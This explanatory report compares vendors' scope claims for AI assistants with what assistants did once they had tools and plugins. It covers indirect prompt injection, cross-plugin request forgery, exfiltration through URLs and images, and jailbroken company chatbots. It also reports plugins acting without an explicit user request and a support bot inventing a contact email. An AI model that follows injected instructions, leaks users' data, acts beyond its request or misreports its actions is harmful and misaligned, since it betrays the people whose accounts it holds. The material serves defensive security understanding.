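# What AI assistants were said to do, and what they did once they had tools and plugins

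## What is a scope claim, and what do tools change?

A scope claim is a vendor's public statement of what an AI assistant does, reads, sends or will not do, such as "It only answers questions about our products" or "it asks before it sends anything". People rely on these claims when they decide which assistant to use and which of their accounts to connect to it. Underneath the assistant is a language model, a program that produces text. In March 2023, OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) introduced plugins, third-party services that ChatGPT could call. The post says that "the only thing language models can do out-of-the-box is emit text", and adds that this text can contain useful instructions but that another process is needed to follow them.

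Plugins supplied a way to act on a model's text. If a model writes "archive the newsletters", nothing is archived unless that line is passed to a program that can log in to a mailbox and carry it out. The model is the same with or without that program, so a statement about the assistant's scope is now a statement about the model, the software that acts on its text, the accounts that software can open, and the text that comes back from them.

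### One tool call, step by step

A tool call is a structured request that the model writes and other software carries out. Suppose a person has connected an assistant to their mailbox and asks for a summary of the latest message from their plumber. The connection might use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard under which programs known as MCP servers offer tools to assistants. Going by Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of that standard, the exchange would run like this:

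1. The application that hosts the assistant asks the mail server program for its list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs the tool expects. The application puts these entries into the model's context, the text from which the model works, together with the user's question.
2. The model writes a request. It consists of a tool's name, say "read message", and the inputs, here the plumber's address.
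3. The application passes the request to the server program, which opens the mailbox and fetches the message.
4. The message comes back as text and the application adds it to the context. The model then writes either the summary or another request, and in the latter case steps 2 to 4 repeat.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states that "the model never runs anything on its own". This is accurate but offers limited reassurance, because the software will run whatever the model requests unless somebody has built a check into step 3. The model also receives only a tool's schema and result, never the code in between, so if the mail tool copied every message to a third party, nothing in the context would show it. The MCP standard partly accounts for this by requiring applications to treat a server's annotations about how its tools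 behave as untrusted unless they trust the server.

The standard is less strict about human approval. A person "should" always be able to refuse a tool call, and the application "should" show the inputs before sending them, to prevent malicious or accidental leaks of private data. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement as "must" does, so a product can omit the approval step and still conform. The list of tools may also change, so a help page written in spring can describe fewer tools than the assistant has in autumn.

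For web search and a few other tools, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers, and several searches may finish before the customer's software receives anything. So the customer usually can't inspect each search before it runs.

### Six kinds of scope claim

A vendor could describe the limits of the mail assistant in six ways. Each description depends on a different part of the system, and each leaves some question unanswered even if it is entirely true.

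| Kind of claim | How a vendor might word it | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | "It only answers questions about your mail." | Mail can be about anything. |
| Type of action or destination | "It reads mail and does not send it." | Reading may involve contact with outside servers, for instance to load a picture. |
| What a tool does | "This tool fetches one message." | The code may do more than its description. |
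| Data access | "It sees only messages that you can open yourself." | Where the contents go afterwards. |
| User approval | "It asks before it sends." | Whether the person can see what will go out, and to whom. |
| Assigned task | "It does what you ask." | Which intermediate steps the request permits. |

Nearly all of these claims contain or imply an "only" or a "not", which makes them hard to prove. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial that security engineers still cite, describes preventing all unauthorized use as a negative requirement, which can be proved only by showing that the designers anticipated every possible threat. A demonstration in which the mail assistant asks before sending doesn't prove that it always asks.

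A claim about what a tool does has two audiences, the user and the model. OpenAI's 2023 plugin format had a separate description for each. Neither description was the code itself, so the user and the model both relied on the developer to describe the plugin accurately.

The assigned task differs from the others because its boundary changes with every request. A mailbox login may let the assistant read ten years of mail when the task involves only one message from a plumber. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried to make this boundary exact for skills, which are installable bundles of instructions and code that teach a task to an agent, an assistant that works over many steps by calling tools. The paper looks at actions that carry some risk, such as reading sensitive data or sending it elsewhere. It counts an action as over-privileged if the user's request did not authorize it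 or if the task still comes out right when the researchers remove it. Forwarding the plumber's message to a spouse is fine if the user asked for that but a violation if the user asked only for a summary, so no fixed list of permitted actions can express the rule. The removal test is also rather strict, because it would flag a harmless extra step that many users would welcome, such as checking the calendar to see whether the plumber's date is free. "It does what you ask" has no agreed meaning at that level of detail, and a vendor can keep the claim true by interpreting it loosely.

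### Instructions from strangers

The example so far has no attacker, but anyone can write to a mailbox, and whatever they write enters the model's context at step 4, in the same stream of text as the user's question. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named this problem indirect prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in content that the assistant is likely to retrieve, and the assistant follows them as if the user had given them. For example, a message that appears to come from the plumber might contain a passage asking the assistant for copies of other mail. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing, who is the victim here. Greshake and colleagues tested the attack on real products of the time, including Microsoft's Bing chat, and on applications they built themselves, and it worked on both.

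Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the broader term "prompt injection", distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into saying things its vendor doesn't want it to say. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), he complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss both as a matter of embarrassing output and miss the risk to their users' data.

Older software had a similar weakness, now mostly fixed, called SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by marking the visitor's text as data, which the database will never execute. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no such distinction between instructions and data. A model only predicts what comes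 next in a run of text, and every technique that labels some of the text "instructions" and some "data" tries to add a distinction that the model itself lacks. The article concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has.

The article proposes a different comparison, with the confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its own authority for a person who lacks it. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an episode at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write in that directory, which also held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the place for debugging output. The operating system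 allowed the compiler to write there because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy observes that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody added the permission. A scope claim can become wrong in the same way. A program that can only summarize mail is safe to describe as a summarizer, however easily its model is fooled, but the description becomes wrong when someone adds a tool for sending mail. Hardy's remedy was to attach authority to each request, so that the compiler would write debugging output with the customer's rights and statistics with its own. David C doubts that this would repair a language model, because it cannot keep its two masters apart, and calls it "inherently confusable".

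### Where a limit can sit

A vendor who wants the mail assistant never to forward messages can set that limit through written instructions, training, a classifier or ordinary code.

Written instructions are the easiest safeguard to add. The vendor puts "never forward mail" in the text that accompanies every conversation, and the model will usually comply. Anthropic states in its documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, that instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the surrounding software allows. The model reads the instruction in the same context as the stranger's message, and may follow the message instead. A stranger can word such a message in endless ways, so nobody can test them all.

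Training puts the limit into the model itself. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, OpenAI has trained language models to search for successful attacks on the agent in its Atlas browser, and it trains updated agent models to resist the attacks they find. This should lower the success rate of attacks like those already found, but it gives no assurance about others. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and The Decoder reported that the company finds deterministic guarantees "challenging".

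A classifier is a separate model that inspects incoming text or proposed actions and blocks those that look wrong. Its reliability can only be stated as a rate. Willison notes that vendors of such filters advertise that they catch 95% of attacks, which is a failing grade in web security. If a filter stops 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries twenty times has about a 64% chance of getting through at least once. Attacks are also becoming harder to recognize by their wording. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the most effective real attacks as increasingly similar to social engineering, the persuasion that con artists use on people. Still, a classifier can examine the action instead of the text that led to it, and some products rely heavily on classifiers. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier reviews actions in the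 user's place, and Willison recorded in 2026 that Anthropic had made this mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

Ordinary code can stand between steps 2 and 3 and refuse the request. This check does not read the stranger's message, however persuasive it was. It is the only one of the four that can give a guarantee, and it guarantees only what its rule covers. Anthropic warns that a Claude Code rule against a certain command matches the command as the model usually writes it, and can miss the same program when the model invokes it in another form. Anthropic therefore does not regard such a rule as a security boundary and points users to a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to files and networks. Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles apply here: complete mediation, which requires a check on every access, and fail-safe defaults, which require the system to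 refuse whatever nobody has expressly permitted. An error in a list of permissions tends to block something useful, so someone soon complains, whereas an error in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed for a long time.

Code can enforce some scope claims much better than others. It can withhold the ability to send mail or restrict the assistant to one folder. It can also make an approval prompt appear, but it can't ensure that anyone reads it. There is no obvious rule to write for "only answers questions about your mail" or "does what you ask", because a model or a person has to judge from the meaning of a sentence or action whether it falls inside the limit. Those claims mostly rest on instructions, training and classifiers, and a careful vendor would word them as tendencies.

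### Least privilege and the lethal trifecta

If the model will sometimes follow the wrong instructions, it makes sense to limit what it can do when that happens. Saltzer and Schroeder stated the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, but also because it leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

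Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, apply the principle to assistants with the example of a mail summarizer. An agent that only summarizes a message does not need tools for sending, forwarding or deleting. If it has those tools while it reads a hostile message, the defence depends entirely on the model refusing to misuse them. A guardrail judges an action after the model has attempted it, whereas Iyer and Babu's approach withholds a risky tool until the task requires it and a trusted source, such as the user's own confirmation, has authorized it. They acknowledge that this protection fails if a hostile message can forge the authorization, and that it does not prevent misuse of a tool the user has properly unlocked; for example, an assistant with permission to reply to a plumber can still put the wrong things in the reply.

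Least privilege applies to one tool at a time, but some dangers come only from combinations. Willison calls the worst of them the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An assistant with all three can follow instructions in a stranger's text to read private data and then send it somewhere its owner did not agree to, a step security people call exfiltration. A mailbox supplies the first two, since it holds private letters and accepts mail from anyone. A tool for sending mail supplies the third, as does any tool that can contact an outside server, even if only to load an image. An assistant that "cannot send mail" may therefore still leak private data. Even with no outward channel, it may delete a message or give its owner a false summary.

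Willison writes that when researchers have reported attacks of this type, vendors have usually fixed their products by closing the outward channel. That works as long as one company controls all the parts. But MCP encourages users to combine tools from different suppliers, none of whom sees the whole combination. One supplier can truthfully say that its mail tool only reads mail, and another that its web tool only fetches pages, yet a user who installs both has assembled the trifecta.

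## Did company chatbots stay on their stated topic?

Many companies have put a chatbot on their website to answer questions about their products, orders or deliveries. Most of these bots had few tools, and tools played no part in the cases where bots made the news for straying from their topic. The bots therefore provide a baseline for comparison with later assistants that had tools and plugins.

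### Bots that strayed

In December 2023 Chris White, a software engineer in California, was browsing the website of a dealership, Chevrolet of Watsonville, when he saw a chat window labelled "powered by ChatGPT". The bot was meant to answer shoppers' questions about cars and service appointments. White wanted to see how general it was, so he asked for a Python script, and the bot wrote one. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) reports that his screenshots spread and others joined in. One user got the bot to accept $1 for a 2024 Chevy Tahoe and, according to Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing*, to call this "a legally binding offer". DailyAI's *Chevy dealer’s chatbot tricked into selling car for $1* (2023) reports that when another user asked for a fast-charging luxury sedan made in America, the bot recommended a Tesla.

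Only the Python script was off topic. The Tahoe and Tesla exchanges were both about cars, though the dealership would not have wanted either.

The dealership honored none of the offers. Fullpath, which supplied the bot, shut it down on that site, and General Motors issued a statement about the "incredible opportunities" of generative AI. Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, said that far more attempts had failed than succeeded and that the bot never disclosed confidential dealership data. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Business Insider read some of the logs and confirmed that the bot had often refused and insisted on discussing cars. About a day after the first reports, The Autopian asked Fullpath's bots questions unrelated to cars, and they refused to answer. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* describes how its testers also failed to get a bargain,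 although the bots did suggest a Land Rover instead. Both tests came after the publicity, so they are weak evidence of how the bots behaved before it.

Amazon announced Rufus in 2024 as a shopping assistant that would recommend products and help customers find them. In March 2026 a user on X posted a "pro tip" for using Anthropic's Claude free of charge through Amazon. In the user's example, Rufus gave a correct formula when asked about turning touch-sensor readings into digital data for robots, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken*. The outlet had less success in its own tests than its headline suggests. Rufus compared x86 and ARM processors at the first attempt, but it broke off partway through answering whether the AI bubble would burst, and the other attempts failed. A reader pointed out that comparing processors is a reasonable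 thing to ask a shop that sells them. Reports also conflict on whether Rufus was using Claude or Amazon's own Nova model. Still, CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) said later that month that Amazon had not tightened the limits, and cited a new example from Ian Jacobs, an analyst at Opus Research.

Pepper is the chatbot of Chipotle, an American restaurant chain. When it launched on Facebook Messenger in June 2020, Marketing Dive described a "concierge bot" that found the nearest restaurant, took the order, and handled payment and loyalty program logins. In March 2026, people began posting examples of Pepper answering programming questions. CX Foundation treated the examples as genuine and wrote that Chipotle had since stopped such conversations. Its example came from a source with something to gain, the chief executive of Docket, which the article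 lists among the companies selling tools for testing bots. But Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, published that June, also reported that Pepper could write Python.

By then, the developer Maksim Soltan had worked out how Pepper's chat function communicated with its servers, and another developer, Rob Dezendorf, had used this to make Pepper the engine of an open-source coding program he named ChipotlAI Max. Dezendorf discussed the project with Gizmodo, which reported that Chipotle quickly changed its product to block the project. This change suggests the connection had worked. Neither Gizmodo nor CX Foundation quotes Chipotle or a software supplier confirming or denying any of this.

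The dates don't quite match. CX Foundation described the problem as fixed on March 24, but on June 5 the project's page, as quoted in *ChipotlAI-Max* (Downes, 2026), still called Pepper "live". The page may have been out of date, or the March fix may not have covered the method the developers used. It is also unclear whose software was involved. Gizmodo and the project page both name Amelia, an IPsoft product, but another supplier, LivePerson, presented Pepper as a success story in its 2024 webinar *Driving OPEX savings and exceptional CX with Pepper, the Chipotle AI bot*. A bot built in 2020 to take burrito orders would have had little need to write Python, so somebody presumably added a general language model later.

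Sierra, a startup that makes customer service agents, built a chatbot for the clothing retailer Gap. Soon after its launch, users got it to discuss sex toys and, as The Information reported, Nazi Germany. Sierra apologized to Gap. Its head of communications blamed a "bad actor" who had tried to jailbreak the bots of more than a dozen clients. EMARKETER's *Gap's AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns* reports that Sierra's abuse detection caught every attempt except the one at Gap, where the guardrails had been "inadvertently misconfigured". Sierra has since corrected them. If this is right, a separate detection system was at least partly responsible for keeping the other clients' bots on topic, and a single wrong setting could remove that protection.

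Chatbots at two other companies strayed from their topic without a malicious user. A reporter from The Information asked the website bot of Glean, an AI search startup, how much vodka to buy for a party of about 20, and it recommended two to three bottles. It then gave medical and legal advice in case a guest got hurt. The bot of AutoRabit, which manages software code, advised first-time users of magic mushrooms to take a smaller dose.

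### Why the wider abilities remain

A company that wants a chatbot for burrito orders can take a general model and give it written instructions, known as a system prompt, to stay on that topic. Companies rarely train a model that knows only about burritos. The general model has also learned programming, history and much else, and it keeps those abilities even when it is instructed not to use them.

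*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured how well system prompts keep chatbots on topic. The researchers wrote prompts for 21 bots, including a bank helper, a medical scheduler and a human resources assistant. Each prompt set out the bot's role, what it should and should not answer, rules for resisting manipulation, a fallback reply and some examples. In English, each bot received 50 questions within its remit and 3,351 exam questions from unrelated subjects. The researchers also had another language model reword the exam questions to look like part of the bot's job without changing their substance.

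Each bot's score is the harmonic mean of the share of proper questions it accepts and its average refusal rate over plain and disguised off-topic questions. GPT-5, for example, refused 98.38% of the plain off-topic questions and 63.35% of the disguised ones, an average of about 80.9%. It accepted 99.05% of proper questions, so its score was 89. The harmonic mean is low if either figure is low, so a bot can't earn a good score by refusing every question.

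| Model | Accepts proper questions | Refuses plain off-topic questions | Refuses disguised off-topic questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 95% | 95% | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 100% | 99% | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 98% | 63% | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 97% | 99% | 37% | 80 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99% | 99% | 29% | 78 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 8% | 78% | 60 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 100% | 70% | 4% | 54 |

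These models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to how the best current ones would do. The differences between the models are more informative. Given the same instructions, the best models of the time nearly always kept to the topic, while some smaller or cheaper ones hardly resisted disguised questions. A restaurant chain with many customers has good reason to choose a cheap model, and customers can't tell from "powered by" and a famous name which version they are talking to. A determined user could lead even the strongest models off topic. Lei and colleagues got both ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer a coding question outside their remit by rewriting it further.

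Answering one disguised question also made a chatbot more likely to answer the next. Llama-3.3, playing the human resources assistant, refused 69% of disguised questions in a fresh conversation but only 3% just after it had answered one. This may partly explain why people who get one silly answer from a company's bot can often go on to get several.

Better instructions help chatbots stay on topic, but they also make some models refuse many proper questions. The researchers added a reminder after each user's message that told the model to go back to its system prompt. Llama-3.3's refusals of disguised questions rose from 4% to 85%, and it still accepted 98% of proper ones. The same reminder made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse 43% of the questions it was supposed to answer.

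The other common remedy is an off-topic filter, a separate classifier that checks a message against the bot's purpose. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) describes how to build one without real user data. The developers define what counts as off-topic, use a language model to generate many varied examples, and train the classifier on those. The paper notes that generated messages may differ from real ones, especially in other languages or where much depends on context, and that "off-topic" is hard to define when a bot's instructions are very open-ended. Rufus has a problem similar to the second one, because Amazon sells books on nearly every subject and almost any question could therefore be a shopping question.

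### Bots that declined

Filters can work well in practice. Substack, a newsletter platform, uses a support bot built by Decagon. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Decagon's software first sorts each message into one of five categories: small talk, a question about Substack's software, a request for the user's own details, a request for an action, or something inappropriate or off-topic. It declines messages in the last category. For a question about Substack's software, it searches Substack's help documents and adds the relevant ones to what the model reads.

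The newsletter's author tried to trick the bot into giving a religious opinion by asking whether posting an article on Substack counts as work on Shabbat. The bot replied that it couldn't help with personal or religious considerations, then explained how to schedule a post in advance. This was better than a flat refusal because it addressed the part of the question that Substack could properly answer. But it was a single test by a polite journalist. The Fullpath logs and Sierra's account of the attacks on its other clients are stronger evidence that bots often stay on topic under pressure, though both come from vendors and neither includes a success rate.

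A strict filter can also flag harmless messages. In 2025 the bot of Virgin Money, a British bank, objected to a customer's use of the word "virgin", according to CX Foundation. Companies also may not want to strictly limit what their bots discuss. A Substack project manager told Understanding AI that users were treating the bot as a consultant and asking it about marketing and growth, and he seemed pleased.

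Jacobs advised companies to enforce a bot's scope in the product, not only in the prompt. Decagon's sorting step does this, but a model does the sorting, so it can still make mistakes. "It only answers questions about our products" fairly describes what most such bots do most of the time, though it was literally false for the six bots that strayed.

### What a failure costs

None of these failures required a tool. A Python script, a robotics formula and a remark about Nazi Germany are all text, which a model can produce without access to any other system. Pepper could handle payments and loyalty accounts, but it didn't use either ability to write code. So giving a chatbot tools doesn't cause it to go off topic, and removing them wouldn't prevent it.

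The consequences were mostly small when chatbots had no tools. CX Foundation called Pepper's lapse a minor embarrassment, saying such incidents become serious only when they involve pricing, refunds, personal data or regulated advice. But it warned that Chipotle had risked spending significant sums on computation for strangers. A law professor who spoke to Gizmodo thought the activity had not meaningfully affected Chipotle's costs, and a lawyer compared it to taking too many free samples at Costco. The bot in Watsonville could write that it had sold a Tahoe but could not transfer the car, so the dealership was able to ignore the sale, though companies are sometimes liable for what their bots tell customers.

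Substack's bot is different because Decagon connected it to the subscriber database and it can cancel subscriptions and offer refunds. If someone talks a bot like this into a refund it should not give, the money may be gone before anyone at the company reads the conversation. An off-topic filter would not help, because a fraudulent refund request is still on topic. So is an attempt to cancel another person's subscription or see their account details.

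Honest users can also run into trouble when a chatbot stays on topic. One reader of Understanding AI commented that he had tried to report a software bug to Substack's bot and asked for a person to email him. The bot promised that someone would, but it made up an email address for him, which he tried several times to correct. Weeks later, he had heard nothing. A bot that can only write text can't keep such a promise, but one with an email tool might have sent his message to a stranger.

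## Did the limits announced with ChatGPT plugins hold?

Like most company chatbots, ChatGPT could at first only write text. That changed on March 23, 2023, when OpenAI began giving a small group of users and developers access to plugins. Expedia, Instacart, Slack, Zapier and eight other companies built the first ones. OpenAI supplied two more, a web browser and a code interpreter that runs programs the model writes. It also published the code for a retrieval plugin, which developers could run on their own servers to let ChatGPT search personal or company documents.

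OpenAI's launch post set limits on what ChatGPT plugins could do. Those limits are specific enough to compare with what researchers found over the next three and a half years.

### The four claims

OpenAI made these claims in the post:

1. The browser was "limited to making GET requests". GET is the ordinary request for fetching a web page, so the browser could retrieve information but could not carry out "transactional" operations such as submitting a form.
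2. Plugins could perform "safe, constrained actions" for a user in response to that user's "explicit request".
3. The retrieval plugin "doesn't have any external effects", because it only searches a database and adds the best results to the conversation.
4. The code interpreter ran in a sandbox with "strict network controls to prevent external internet access".

OpenAI qualified most of these limits. It said that allowing only GET requests "reduces (but does not eliminate)" certain risks. The retrieval plugin still carried a risk to "data authorization and privacy", so developers were to add only documents they had the right to share. OpenAI called keeping the sandbox offline "the right initial tradeoff", which left it free to allow internet access later.

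The post did not qualify its claim about explicit requests, but it did include a general warning. Before the release, OpenAI's testers had found that plugins, "if released without safeguards", could perform prompt injection, send fraudulent email, bypass safety restrictions and misuse information sent to them. OpenAI said that it had put several safeguards in place and was using the findings to design more.

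The post also says that the model called the plugins users had switched on "as needed to fulfill user intent", which is hard to reconcile with "explicit request". In practice, the model decided what the user had requested, based on everything in its context.

The post records what OpenAI told people in 2023 when they were deciding whether to connect their accounts. It is now labeled "This launch post is outdated" and is not a reliable guide to ChatGPT today.

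### Browsing that only retrieves

To fetch a page, a browser has to send the page's address to the website. The address of a page of search results, for instance, usually includes the search terms. Websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that if someone tricks a model into requesting an address that contains private information, the website's owner can read that information in the logs. The attack doesn't require a form, and a rule that allows only GET requests doesn't prevent it, because the rule restricts the type of request but not its contents.

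ChatGPT could also cause such requests without the browsing plugin. It could put images from other websites into its replies, and the user's device would fetch each image as soon as the reply appeared. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported this to OpenAI in early 2023. In his post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he recalls that OpenAI had little interest in fixing it. Microsoft's Bing Chat had the same weakness, and Microsoft restricted which images it could load in May 2023.

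OpenAI's first fix, in December 2023, made ChatGPT check whether an image was "safe" before displaying it. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, found this odd because OpenAI could have blocked all images from outside sites. Rehberger found ways around the check, and OpenAI had left it out of its Mac and iPhone apps. Further protections followed around August 2025.

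OpenAI described the current rule in January 2026. It runs a crawler, a program that explores the public web without access to anyone's conversations, and keeps a list of the addresses it finds. ChatGPT may fetch an address on the list automatically. If an address isn't on the list, ChatGPT either looks for another source or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. OpenAI reasons that an address that is already public is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. It had considered listing trusted websites instead, but many of those can forward visitors to other sites, and a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would stop reading them.

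This claim is much narrower than the one from 2023, and better. OpenAI promises only to prevent a quiet leak "through the URL itself" and says the rule does not make web pages trustworthy or browsing safe in general. Rehberger considers the rule a significant improvement, though he thinks small amounts of information can still get out. He also worries that some developers inside OpenAI won't know about the protection and will leave it out of new features, as happened with the apps.

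Willison tested the protection in January 2026 on a new tool that downloads files. ChatGPT refused to download from an address he had made it assemble, because the address had not already appeared in the conversation. Another tool accepted a short assembled address, but a filter blocked a longer one containing his earlier messages. In *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files* (2026), Willison concluded that the arrangement was probably safe and wondered how it would fare against a more determined attacker. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), researchers extracted chat data in November 2026 through a different feature, the preview of web code, even with OpenAI's stricter Lockdown Mode on. OpenAI has patched the flaw.

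### Actions at a user's explicit request

Rehberger found out almost by accident that a plugin would also act on a stranger's request. When he had ChatGPT open a web page, it then searched for flights with the Expedia plugin because text on the page called for a search. An unwanted flight search is harmless, so he looked for a plugin that could do more.

Zapier's plugin could read a user's email, files and workplace chats. Users gave it access through OAuth, a standard that lets one service act in a person's account on another without learning the password. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, Rehberger describes a demonstration in which the user asked ChatGPT only to visit a page with WebPilot, a browsing plugin from another developer. The page contained instructions that Rehberger had written. Following them, ChatGPT used Zapier to read the user's latest email, then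 had WebPilot request an address that contained a summary of it, which sent the summary to a server Rehberger had chosen.

On May 19, 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT plugins launched, Willison reported a demonstration in which prompt injection stole private data through them, in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*. He called it the first working demonstration of this kind he had seen.

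No plugin malfunctioned. WebPilot fetched the addresses it received. Zapier had the user's permission to read the mail and relied on ChatGPT to pass on only what the user wanted. ChatGPT was the confused deputy because it treated text from a web page as if the user had typed it, and so misused the user's authority.

Rehberger named the attack cross-plugin request forgery, after cross-site request forgery, an older attack in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send a command to another system, for example to change the settings of the visitor's home router. A forged browser command does its damage by changing something. The plugin version is worse in one respect, because Rehberger pointed out that a command to read something is also dangerous, since ChatGPT had several ways of sending out what it had read. The attacker doesn't have to own the web page and only needs to be able to add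 text to it.

Zapier responded quickly by requiring users to confirm actions while logged in. Without the login requirement, an attacker could have made ChatGPT click the confirmation link. But this change protected only Zapier's plugin. Rehberger wanted OpenAI to protect all plugins by stopping one from triggering another by default, and by showing users which plugin was about to run and what data it would receive.

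OpenAI instead put a requirement on developers. Its guidelines now stated that it would reject any plugin that took actions without asking the user to confirm them. To check whether this was happening, Rehberger downloaded the descriptions of all 445 approved plugins and found that 51 of them (about 11%) used OAuth, which suggested that they could act in a user's account on another service. Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* reports that he sampled a few of the 51 and found more that were open to the attack, but how many of the 51 were vulnerable is unknown.

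Rehberger's main example was Chat with Code, a plugin that worked with GitHub, where programmers store and share code. A malicious web page could use the plugin to copy a user's private code or make all the user's private projects public. OpenAI had approved the plugin, although it acted without asking the user to confirm. Rehberger wrote that he had contacted OpenAI about such problems at least four times, with little result. He also tried to contact the developers of individual plugins, but some never replied, and some of the web addresses they had given no longer worked.

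An accident finally led to the plugin's removal. A user who had switched on Chat with Code together with a plugin for reading links posted on Reddit that ChatGPT had created a GitHub issue, a public note attached to a project, "by itself". Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* recounts that the case reached the front page of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and that a few hours later OpenAI removed Chat with Code for failing to ask for confirmation. The case is awkward for OpenAI's claim in a way that Rehberger's demonstrations are not, because the plugin acted without an explicit request and there seems to have been no attacker. However, this is a single user's report, and the full conversation might make ChatGPT's behavior look less strange.

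#### Plugins that the user never chose

The claim also assumed that users had picked the plugins themselves. In the summer of 2023, researchers at Salt Labs, part of the security company Salt Security, found that when ChatGPT received an approval code from a plugin's website, it did not check that the user had started the installation. An attacker could therefore send a link that installed a plugin of the attacker's choosing, connected to the attacker's credentials. According to SecurityWeek, the victim only had to click the link and would not see a request to confirm. The plugin could then receive whatever the victim typed.

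Salt Security (2024) described two further flaws, both of which let an attacker take over accounts:

- PluginLab, a toolkit that developers used for building plugins, did not properly check who was asking for a login code. An attacker could obtain a code that stood for somebody else. The researchers showed this with AskTheCode, a plugin that connected ChatGPT to GitHub, and the victim did not have to click on anything.
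- Several plugins did not check where they were sending a user's login code, so an attacker could have the code delivered to the wrong place. The example here was a plugin named Charts, and the victim did have to click on a link.

These were ordinary mistakes in web logins, of a kind programmers made long before language models, and none of them involved fooling a model. Better training for ChatGPT would not have reduced the risk, and neither would reading every reply carefully. Salt Security sells protection for this sort of connection between services, but it also reported that the companies had fixed all the flaws quickly and that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting them.

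From March 19, 2024, users could no longer install new plugins or start conversations with those they had, according to Vulners. Plugins were replaced by GPTs, customized versions of ChatGPT that anyone can build. GPTs can contact outside services through "Actions", which send those services parts of what the user types. Before an Action runs, a dialog shows the user the destination and the data, which is close to what Rehberger had asked for. ChatGPT's newer connected apps offer the strictest version of the 2023 promise as an option, an "Always ask" setting that requires approval for every action. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) advises users to turn it on.

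### Retrieval without external effects

OpenAI reasoned that a search with the retrieval plugin changes nothing. The plugin searches a database and copies the most relevant passages into the conversation, leaving the database as it was. This reasoning is correct when the plugin is used alone and in its basic setup.

But ChatGPT keeps working after the search, with the passages in its context and the user's other plugins available. In Rehberger's demonstration, Zapier also only read the user's email, and ChatGPT then sent it out through WebPilot. A private document from the retrieval plugin could have leaked the same way. The passages could also contain hostile instructions, because OpenAI listed email among the sources people might search, and strangers can send email.

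In one setup, the claim is wrong even in its narrow sense. OpenAI's repository for the plugin includes an example, *ChatGPT Retrieval Plugin with Memory*, that lets ChatGPT save snippets of a conversation to the database and retrieve them later. Writing to a database outside the conversation is an external effect by any usual definition. A developer has to switch the feature on, but one who had read only the launch post might do so without noticing that the post's description no longer applied. If a hostile passage got into the database, it could also reappear in later conversations.

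OpenAI's warning about "data authorization and privacy" is about putting the wrong documents into the database, and includes little about where correctly added documents might go afterwards.

### A sandbox without internet access

When Willison examined the sandbox in January 2026, programs in it still couldn't contact outside servers directly. But by December 2024, OpenAI had already given ChatGPT a second way to run Python, in an editor called canvas. Willison noted that canvas ran the code in the user's own browser and displayed a warning that the code could make network requests. Whether Python code in ChatGPT could access the internet therefore depended on which of the two ways the user ran it.

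By January 2026 the sandbox could also install software packages, which are ready-made components for building programs. A server inside OpenAI fetched them from the public collections. Willison found no documentation for this feature. He discovered it by experimenting after he noticed an unfamiliar tool in ChatGPT's description of its own work, and he confirmed that free accounts had it too.

#### Name lookups

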